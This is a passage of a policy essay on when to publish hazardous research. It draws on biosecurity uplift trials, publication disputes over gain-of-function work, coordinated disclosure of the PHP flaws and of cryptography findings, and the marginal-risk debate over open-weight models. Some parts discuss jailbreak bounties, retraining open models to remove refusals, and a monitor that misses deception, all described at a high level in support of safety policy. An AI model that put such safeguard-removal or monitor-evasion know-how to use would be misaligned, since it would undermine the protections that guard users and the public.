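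*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or in weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. The paper notes that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living systems. It concludes that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The number of trained people shows that the skills can be learned, but it is weaker evidence that someone working alone and in secret would learn them, since most of those students had teachers.

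The trial gives some support to their view. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on technique and a trained eye.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered a different explanation for the poor results in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reread the participants' conversations with the AI models and their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on one task whose early steps are done entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 participants with AI who reached this point as having made the right choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice and that only 29 participants had started the hands-on work with a plan that could succeed, of whom 12 succeeded.

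So the success rate for the manual part of the task may have been as high as 41%, not the 21% that the earlier count implied. That estimate is probably slightly high, because people who spotted the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill came from a lack of knowledge, which better models can supply. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

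Trained scientists still seem to get less help from AI with lab experiments than with desk work, according to a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Tacit knowledge therefore remains a barrier, but a smaller one than the trial's headline result suggested, and judgments based on mid-2025 models are already out of date.

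### Three disputes over publication

The best-known debates over publishing dangerous biology research took place before anyone had run trials to measure uplift, so the people deciding whether to publish had to guess at it.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The general methods were public, some of the genetic changes had already appeared in wild viruses, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The research added proof that such a virus could spread between mammals and the particular combination of changes that allowed it to.

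In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Kawaoka objected in *Nature* that enough information was already public for someone to make a transmissible virus, so cutting details from the paper would hinder honest researchers without stopping anyone else. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the board considered revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

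Kawaoka's argument was about the ingredients, but the board was worried about the combination, much as in the case of the hydrogen bomb article. Apart from prior publication, one reason for release was that public health workers could use the details to watch for dangerous changes in wild flu viruses. No system existed for giving the details only to those workers, so withholding them from the public meant withholding them from almost all of the workers too. Flu researchers paused this kind of work for about a year, and the United States introduced its first policy on overseeing "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that others could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

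The botulinum dispute ended differently. In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what appeared to be an eighth type of botulinum toxin, found in a baby with botulism. The seven known types had public genetic sequences and available treatments, but no antitoxin seemed to work on the new one. After consulting several federal agencies, Barash and Arnon announced the discovery in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* but withheld the sequence until a treatment was available.

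In this case, the claim that the information was already known came only after later laboratory work. Other scientists found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types, and in 2015 researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. By then the sequence was public. Withholding it temporarily did patients little harm, but made it harder for other laboratories to check the claim that the toxin was new and untreatable, which was the only reason for withholding the sequence. A restricted tier that included a few independent laboratories from the start might have settled the question sooner.

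The horsepox researchers made the boldest use of the "already public" argument. The virus's genetic sequence and the general technique for building a virus from synthetic DNA had been public for years. The paper added practical detail and proof that the technique worked for this family of viruses. When David Evans called all of this well known, he was assuming an expert baseline, in the terms of the uplift trials, but the paper went beyond what even Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist, knew how to do.

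Nobody with authority over the whole question decided it. The Alberta team described its work to a World Health Organization committee in 2016. Two journals turned the paper down before the committee at *PLOS ONE*'s publisher approved it. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, some American oversight applies only to federally funded work, so a private sponsor could have avoided it even if the laboratory had been in the United States.

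### American policy in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, replaced the policies that grew out of these disputes. It implements a May 2025 executive order and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that could seriously harm society and that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread more easily or resist treatment. Bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent is one of the seven, so a new project like the horsepox one would at least need review if it sought federal money.

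Researchers and a committee at their institution must assess the risks of any work that might fall under the ban. A single independent body then reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days. An institution or researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Privately funded research remains largely outside the policy. According to the policy, stopping that research would require new legislation.

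The policy does not list public availability as a factor. Researchers must consider "informational" risks, and the definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, but work that repeats published material is not exempt. This omission makes sense for experiments, because a dangerous organism can escape from a laboratory whether or not its recipe is in a journal, so prior publication affects only part of the risk. The omission makes less sense for decisions about publication, which should give some weight to what readers could already find. Reviewers could presumably still consider this under "other relevant information", but the policy does not specify how much weight to give it or what baseline to use.

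The rules on publication are mild. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and the status of the review. Editors "could consider" stricter review for worrying manuscripts. Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list. But the White House is to set up a group to follow developments where AI and biology meet.

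Much of the policy is still being worked out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant recipients, said the agency was working with others to put it into effect. Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. An earlier suspension of funding stays in force until the new system is running. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will support.

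### What carries over to interpretability

Interpretability researchers could use the same basic method at low cost to find out what a packaged tool adds to a published paper. They could recruit people with different levels of skill and ask them to change some harmless habit of an open-weight model, such as its tendency to end every answer with a question. One group would have access to everything already public, including AI assistants, and the other would also have the new tool. The researchers could check each result in minutes, whereas Active Site needed eight weeks and a laboratory. Goodfire, Anthropic and the team that studied refusal did not report a trial of this kind with their releases.

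Even a group that cannot run a trial can state its baseline, as in "This adds nothing for an engineer who has read the 2024 paper and can write the code." A reviewer can examine that claim more easily than "This is already public," which doesn't specify for whom.

The comparison with biology has limits, because an interpretability output seldom causes harm directly. It usually changes a model, and the changed model then helps a person. The uplift from the release is therefore roughly a product of two differences:

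$$\text{uplift} = (q_1 - q_0) \times (s_1 - s_0)$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares of interested people who obtain a working altered model with and without the release, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares who succeed at the harmful task with and without such a model. The formula assumes that the model helps people who could get it only through the release about as much as it helps everyone else.

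In the earlier invented example, a packaged tool raised the share of people who could alter a model from 1% to 8%. If the altered model raises success at some harmful task from 5% to 7%, the tool produces 14 extra successes among 10,000 people. If the altered model is a better one and raises success from 5% to 45%, the same tool produces 280. A trial that measured only how many people could alter a model would miss this twentyfold difference.

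Biosecurity trials can help estimate the second factor. Active Site's participants used models with the companies' safety classifiers turned off, so their results roughly indicate what a novice in 2025 could have gained from a model without safeguards. If that gain was small, a tool for removing safeguards could not have added much to the same task, however easy it was to use. But the result covers only one kind of harm, one kind of user and models that are more than a year old. Fraud, harassment and encouragement to violence do not require the tacit laboratory knowledge that novices lack.

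## Coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities

The dispute over bird flu research was hard to settle partly because nobody had a way to give the details only to the people who needed them. Software security has had a way to do this for decades, called coordinated disclosure. A person who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public, and publishes the details once a fix is available or a deadline has passed. AI researchers have borrowed the idea since at least 2019, when OpenAI described its delayed release of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", as Shevlane and Dafoe recount.

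### From private report to publication

The procedure usually runs as follows:

1. The finder privately reports the flaw to the vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the software.
2. The report starts a clock. When it runs out, the finder will publish whether or not the vendor has acted.
3. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a fix, or patch. It may share the patch early with companies that distribute the software, under an embargo, which is a promise to say nothing until an agreed date.
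4. The vendor releases the patch and urges users to install it.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, often some weeks later so that users have time to update.

Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Under its *90+30 policy*, if the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, allows 45 days by default. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix means changing an established standard.

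Deadlines exist because some vendors would otherwise delay acting on reports. Google Project Zero (2019) found that one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and that another doubled how regularly it issued security updates. Those figures come from the team that sets the deadlines, but they fit its record of extending them in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One of the ten was Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that no company could fix alone. Their details came out 216 days after the first report.

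### Publicity as a reason to hurry

When attackers are already using a flaw, security teams shorten the disclosure deadline because users under attack need a patch, or at least a warning, as soon as possible. Under the prior-publication test, the attacks would instead be a reason to regard publication as harmless, since the people most likely to misuse the flaw evidently have it already.

Disclosure policies also don't treat a flaw known to some attackers as known to all of them. If the vendor delivers a patch within the seven-day deadline, Project Zero still waits 30 days before publishing the details. A flaw known only to one spy agency can do far more damage once criminals learn of it too.

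In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero separates the warning about a flaw more sharply from the details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). Companies that build on the product learn to expect a patch, while attackers get little information they can use. The trial also covers flaws found by Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding them, and keeps the deadline at 90 days.

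### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives a frank account of how long the patches took.

A PHP developer had found the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody could find a way to exploit it, and every possible fix would have broken something. The security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on a fix, and work stalled for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that root cause the same day. The security firm Wiz followed with its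 own report on 24 August.

The PHP flaw was known in 2024 but seemed useless, yet in 2026 attackers could have used it to take over much of the web. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes the change to new researchers and some help from AI. An author who decides that a finding about a model's internals is too theoretical to matter is making the same judgment the PHP team made in 2024, and that judgment may become wrong just as quickly.

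The maintainers planned to publish on Thursday 22 October, but news of the flaws leaked two days earlier. According to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026), screenshots of an anonymous post spread on social media, and a security company then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Calif had also accidentally published a video of its attack. It deleted the video, but copies circulated and, the foundation said, sped up work on exploits.

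PHP's maintainers reacted as the theory of coordinated disclosure would suggest. They brought the patch forward by a day, and could not go faster because they were still packaging it. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes their advance notice, which reserved the right to release even earlier if details became public or attacks began.

Chainguard, a software distributor, had received the patch under embargo. It treated the leak as permission to ship the patch to its own customers early on the Wednesday, before the official release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploits justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports are not credible. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports the foundation's objection that attackers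 could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

Lorenc's reasoning resembles the prior-publication test and has the same weakness. By Wednesday morning the existence of the flaws was public, but the patch, which would show an attacker exactly which code was at fault, was not. Chainguard's customers gained a few hours of protection, while everyone else lost a few hours of secrecy. That trade might have been worth making if reliable evidence had shown attackers already breaking into servers, but even then it would have been better to press for an earlier release to everyone.

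The rumours were of little use to defenders either. Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, found that they were right about how serious the problem was but got most of the practical details wrong. The most commonly recommended temporary protection applied only to the less serious flaw. A site owner who followed that advice and felt safe would have been worse off than one who had waited for the patch.

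The extent of the harm is still disputed. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak, with mass activity soon after the patches. But not every attempt succeeds, and SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, describes the situation later that month. Hundreds of websites had gone offline as a precaution. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the alarm had been an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle this, because the alarm may have prevented others.

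### How often others find the same flaw

The value of keeping a flaw secret while it is being fixed depends on how likely someone else is to find it. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla looked for signs that finding and fixing flaws was depleting the supply in several widely used programs, and found no clear evidence of it. If the supply is so large that fixes barely reduce it, an attacker is unlikely to find any particular flaw, and publishing it, even with a patch, may expose users who update slowly to attacks that would never have happened.

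Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND later put a number on this in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They studied more than 200 privately held flaws and exploits, and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else publishes a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is about

$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^{90/365} \approx 1.4\%$$

The true chance of rediscovery is higher than these figures, because criminals and governments that find a flaw usually keep it secret. Still, based on these figures, a vendor could reasonably take 90 days to fix a flaw.

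AI probably makes rediscovery more common, because many people can now point similar models at the same code. PHP's worst flaw had been in the language for more than a decade when two teams reported its root cause on the same day and a third did so within two weeks. This is only one case, and it may overstate the effect. Calif was working under an OpenAI programme for auditing open-source software, so two of the teams were examining the same software at the same time for related reasons. If rediscovery had risen to, for illustration, 50% a year, the chance of it happening during a 90-day embargo would be about 16%, and a vendor would have much more reason to worry about each extra week.

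AI has not sped up every part of the work equally, which can make shorter deadlines hard to meet. The PHP fix changed 390 files and took 71 days from Calif's report to release, even though it was the security team's top priority, so it would have missed a 45-day deadline. The people writing it were also dealing with many other reports. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 numbered vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors where a person reads every report before it gets a verdict. A shorter deadline would do little for such a team without more people or better tools, and might produce worse patches.

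When someone is deciding whether to release information about a model's internals, frequent rediscovery strengthens the second premise of the prior-publication argument, that misusers could easily get the information. But it does so only for misusers who are searching with comparable tools, and it doesn't show whether anyone can repair the problem.

### Why disclosure may help less in AI

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the case for publishing software flaws depends on facts about software that AI researchers often take for granted. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. It reaches users quickly, often through automatic updates, and a website's owner can protect all its visitors at once. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Publication therefore usually helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the vendor has had time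 to act.

Much misuse of AI exploits habits and institutions instead of code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The vulnerability was that people trust a familiar voice, a habit that is useful, deeply ingrained and impossible to patch. Telling everybody to be more suspicious may lead people to distrust true information too.

A common reply is that defenders can use the published research to detect AI-generated material. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that attackers can train against the detector. When the makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered its articles through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Even detection that works may be impractical, since catching the fake executive might have required software to monitor ordinary telephone calls.

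They add that defenders may need publication less than attackers do. A large technology company with hundreds of AI researchers will often discover a threat to its platform by itself, while a small-time fraudster will not. They tentatively conclude that publishing will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

The PHP flaws suggest that this comparison is too favorable to software disclosure, which helps defenders on balance but only exposes the many people who never receive a patch. The patches covered only versions 8.2 and later, and Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that roughly half of vulnerable systems may never receive one. At least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions that PHP no longer supports. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the first PHP2Shell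 fix was incomplete and that the November patches included another.

The claim about AI also needs qualifying. Shevlane and Dafoe list centralisation as one factor that makes a fix easy to spread, and a closed model is about as centralised as a product can be, since its developer can change it for every user in an afternoon. For internals research, the difference between closed and open-weight models may therefore matter more than the difference between AI and software.

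### Two disclosures about cryptography

In late 2026 AI companies had to decide what to do with two sets of findings about cryptography, and they handled them very differently.

The first concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several new encryption standards meant to resist attacks by quantum computers rely on hard problems about lattices. An internal Anthropic model found a quantum attack on some of these problems. Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day.

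The panel explained why the attack was important in theory and harmless for now. Ignoring smaller factors, its running time is

$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured component and $k$ is the number of components. If $k$ stays fixed and $n$ grows, this rises far more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. But the American standards keep $n$ at 256 and gain security by raising $k$, so the improvement does not directly apply to them. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number far larger than that of the atoms in the observable universe, would fall well short of breaking the weakest version. The panel still expected the attack to improve. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, use the strongest settings they can, and design systems so that they can replace one scheme quickly.

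Without that assessment, the announcement could easily have done harm. A reader who saw only that AI had found an attack on the new standards might have stayed with older encryption, which a quantum computer could break far more easily. Giving a few experts private access for two weeks was enough to prevent this, with almost no delay.

The second set of findings concerned encryption in use today. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. On 2 December officials urged a faster move to the new standards, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have not said when they will publish them. They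 are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

In this case, two groups already had the information and others may soon have it. Anthropic cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies treated this as a reason to prompt defenders to act while keeping the method private, though someone applying the prior-publication test loosely could have used it to justify publishing. The weakness is in the mathematics, so no patch can repair it, and replacing the encryption takes years.

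Withholding the method has drawbacks, which Soghoian (2026) describes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The government would not name the affected systems, and the experts who knew were, as Soghoian understood it, sworn to secrecy. The public and the security community had to rely on incomplete information that might be wrong. An organisation that does not know which of its systems are weak cannot decide what to replace first. Attackers also learn from the warning that there is something to find, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard. Naming the affected systems while withholding the attack would help defenders more, but it would also show attackers where to look. Outsiders cannot judge whether the benefit outweighs the risk without knowing how hard the attack is to rediscover.

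### Who would fix a model?

Coordinated disclosure needs a vendor, a possible fix, and users who will install it. Some interpretability findings meet all three conditions. Suppose an outside researcher discovers that a closed model's internal monitor misses a certain kind of deception. The developer is the vendor. It can retrain the monitor or change the signals the monitor reads, and the new version takes effect everywhere at once. Publishing the old weakness after that reveals little that an attacker could use, and it lets other developers check their own monitors. A publication deadline would also stop the developer from suppressing the report.

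Other outputs have no vendor. A general method for training sparse autoencoders is not a flaw in anyone's product, so a 90-day wait would achieve nothing because there would be nothing to repair.

Findings about how open-weight models refuse harmful requests are the hardest to fit into coordinated disclosure. The developer can release a better version, but people who have already downloaded the weights still have the old one, and they may be the people the fix is meant to stop. The 758,000 addresses running outdated PHP pose a similar problem, but their owners are the likely victims of an attack and so have every reason to update.

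If Arditi and colleagues had told the developers of all 13 models about their refusal result 90 days before announcing it, the copies already downloaded would have been no safer at the end of that period. But developers could have tested their unreleased models against the method and perhaps delayed a release. Companies that run open-weight models for customers could have added filters around them. These are good reasons for a private warning, and they suggest timing it around upcoming releases instead of a fixed number of days.

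However, the list of people to warn would be long, because a finding that holds across many models concerns every developer of those models and the companies that modify and host them. PHP's embargo failed two days before it was due to end, even though PHP had a single security team and a known set of distributors.

If evidence shows that people are already using a technique to misuse open-weight models, researchers following the security rule would warn developers and hosts at once. The rule would not necessarily justify posting a polished version of the technique. Early publication of a software vulnerability is tolerable because users can then protect themselves, but most potential victims of model misuse, such as the targets of scam calls, could do very little with the technical details.

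### Reporting flaws in AI systems

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025), written by more than thirty researchers in AI, security, law and policy, proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI. Outside researchers would submit standard reports that identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of harms, not only conventional security holes, and promise not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith. Because a flaw in one model often appears in others, a shared centre would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect.

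That last proposal addresses the problem of having many people to warn, but a centre holding records of unfixed flaws in many models would attract thieves. Legal protection matters most for closed models, where the developer can suspend a researcher's account. Someone studying downloaded weights doesn't need an account, but may have nobody to report to.

AI developers have adopted parts of coordinated disclosure unevenly. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 through the bounty platform HackerOne for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many questions. OpenAI offered the same sum for a universal jailbreak that could get past its biological safeguards, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such bounties give researchers a private way to report flaws and a reason to use it. But they cover only a few kinds of flaw in a company's own products, and a non-disclosure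 agreement with no end date removes the publication deadline that pushes software vendors to act.

CIRG urged AI companies to share which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort they had spent trying, information that bounties rarely produce. The equivalent for model internals would be for a developer to report which attempts to switch off a model's safeguards had failed and how much work went into them. An outside researcher could use such a record to judge how hard a technique is to rediscover. Authors who call something "already public" now mostly have to guess this.

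## Marginal risk in the debate over open-weight models

Companies that release open-weight models, and governments deciding whether to stop them, have argued for years about marginal risk. This is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. The idea closely resembles the prior-publication test and applies marginal harm to a whole model. The outcome of the argument affects anyone who publishes a tool for an open-weight model, because the tool is useless to a misuser who cannot get the weights.

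### Six steps and two examples

In early 2024 one side of the debate would point to something dangerous that an open model could do, and the other would answer that people could do it already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to make the disagreement more precise. Some of them worked at Meta, Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which release or host open models. They divided an assessment into six steps, based on how security engineers analyse threats, and applied it to two kinds of misuse:

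| Step | Searching software for flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups, who target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools | Photoshop, and a Telegram bot that made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, bug bounties, defenders' own searches | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
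| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful use | Several real cases, with models tuned to imitate a particular person |
| 5. Ease of defending | Fairly easy, since defenders can use the same models | Hard, since the models run on a phone |
| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will keep misusing the models already released |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) rates the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software vulnerabilities and considerable for non-consensual sexual images. Its framework includes assessing the risk that exists without open models, the defenses already in place, and how easily people can defend against new risks. An author who says that something is "already public" has usually assessed only the existing risk. Assessing defenses as well can change the answer, because a release that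 adds little for attackers may still do harm if nobody can defend against it.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it cannot show an added risk by itself. An incomplete study also cannot rule out an added risk, and neither can the small RAND and OpenAI trials they cited on biological weapons.

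Kapoor and colleagues said their framework was not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh added risks against benefits, and it covers only risks that someone has already identified.

### The American government adopts the comparison

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, used the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden had ordered. The report counted only the risks that open weights add to those of closed models and other existing technology. The agency considered restricting, monitoring or actively promoting open weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict them for the time being. It recommended that the government instead gather evidence, evaluate it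 and act if necessary. FedScoop noted that such action could eventually include limits on access.

NTIA also suggested testing the strongest closed models as a "leading indicator" of what open models would be able to do later. If a closed model can already do something dangerous, a developer may argue that an open model with the same ability adds little risk. NTIA's use of the comparison is more cautious, because a government can treat the closed model's ability as a warning to prepare before the open model arrives.

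In January 2025 another part of the same department wrote the comparison into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open one, on the reasoning that nobody would steal a weaker model when a better one was free to download. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review observed that the second exemption let the threshold "float upwards" as developers published stronger models.

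The reasoning about theft was sensible, but it let one developer's decision change the rules for everyone else. If any company, anywhere, had published a model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become free to export, regardless of whether anyone in government thought publishing it was wise.

Measuring models by computing operations caused another problem. By the lawyers' reading, a closed model was exempt from control if its developer trained it with fewer operations than the strongest open model. But the Bureau of Industry and Security itself stated that closed developers had private techniques for getting more capability from the same amount of computing. A closed model could therefore have been more capable than any open one and still exempt.

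The bureau defended the exemption for open weights partly by pointing to what was already available. It also judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks "for now", and mentioned small research groups studying the safety of models. At the time, it knew of no open model above the threshold. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. That is a fair criticism of how the rule treated open models, but the bureau mainly wanted to prevent the theft of the strongest closed models, which the rule still covered.

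The floating threshold was never tested in practice, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that officials had been told not to enforce it and that a replacement would follow. According to Forkast, a newer federal process for reviewing powerful models also leaves out open-weight ones, although the administration has indicated that this could change. Forkast objects that once someone finds a problem in a released model, it is too late to do anything about the weights.

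### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI tested marginal risk more directly before it released two open-weight models in August 2025. For the larger model, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that could have different answers. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

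Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can alter. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Retraining reduced refusals to nearly zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

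The biology version beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the rest. The closer comparison was with three open models that people could already download:

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
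| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 |
| Troubleshooting real laboratory work | Clearly ahead of all three |

On outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The hacking version was weaker. Like o3, it never got through a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching copied code might have time for that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network would not.

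OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach "High" and that its release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. Wallace and colleagues had retrained only their own model, so the other three probably looked weaker than an attacker could have made them. This would tend to overstate the risk added by the release. However, they compared only test scores, and a model that is easier to retrain or makes up fewer facts could add more risk than its scores suggest.

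They published only an outline of the retraining and kept the retrained weights private, even though "uncensored" versions of other open models were easy to find.

### Small steps

Wallace and colleagues also warned about the limits of comparing a model only with those already available. They wrote that a series of open releases could bring the frontier to a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements".

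Suppose that developers agree to release an open-weight model only if it raises the expected number of serious incidents by no more than 10% over the best open model already available. If they release twelve such models a year, and each raises the risk by the full 10%, then the risk after one year, compared with the start, is

$$1.1^{12} \approx 3.1$$

and after two years it is

$$1.1^{24} \approx 9.8$$

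Every developer has kept to the agreement, yet the risk is almost ten times what it was, and nobody ever approved a tenfold increase.

Imprecise tests make gradual increases harder to notice. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several percentage points wide. If each new model scores 3 points higher than the last, and the test cannot distinguish 3 points from chance, ten successive developers can truthfully report no significant difference from the previous model, even though the tenth model scores 30 points above the starting point. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, as the uplift trials did, would reveal the increase.

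One reply is that a developer who refuses alone achieves little. If one of the 24 developers in the example withholds its model and the others carry on as before, the final risk is about 9.0 times the starting level instead of 9.8, and the developer's honest users lose the whole benefit of the model. This is a good argument for a company whose model merely matches others, but a much weaker one for a company whose model would be the strongest available, because real releases add unequal amounts of risk and a few leading developers account for most of the rise.

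Another reply is that defenders gain from open models too. The example assumes that defences never improve, but they can in software security, where Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to use language models to find flaws and recognise malicious programs. For sexual images, defenders gain hardly anything comparable. So greater capability does not always bring an equal rise in harm, but the benefit to defenders has to be shown for each kind of misuse.

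Developers can also add an absolute ceiling, as OpenAI did with its "High" threshold. In the example, a ceiling of three times the original risk would allow eleven releases, which would raise the risk to about 2.9 times its original level, but not a twelfth. The twelfth developer might reasonably complain that its model was no worse a step than the other eleven, but keeping the total below any limit requires stopping someone.

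A ceiling works only if developers keep to it after a competitor breaks it, but some company policies have allowed developers to relax their limits in that case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision, on the grounds that the company's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The highest threshold in Meta's framework of February 2025 also depended on a comparison with what else was available, because it applied to a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe.

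These provisions revert from a risk ceiling to a marginal test just when the ceiling would start to matter. OpenAI's condition about overall risk limits this somewhat, but OpenAI, which wants to compete, also judges whether the condition is met.

### How far behind open models are

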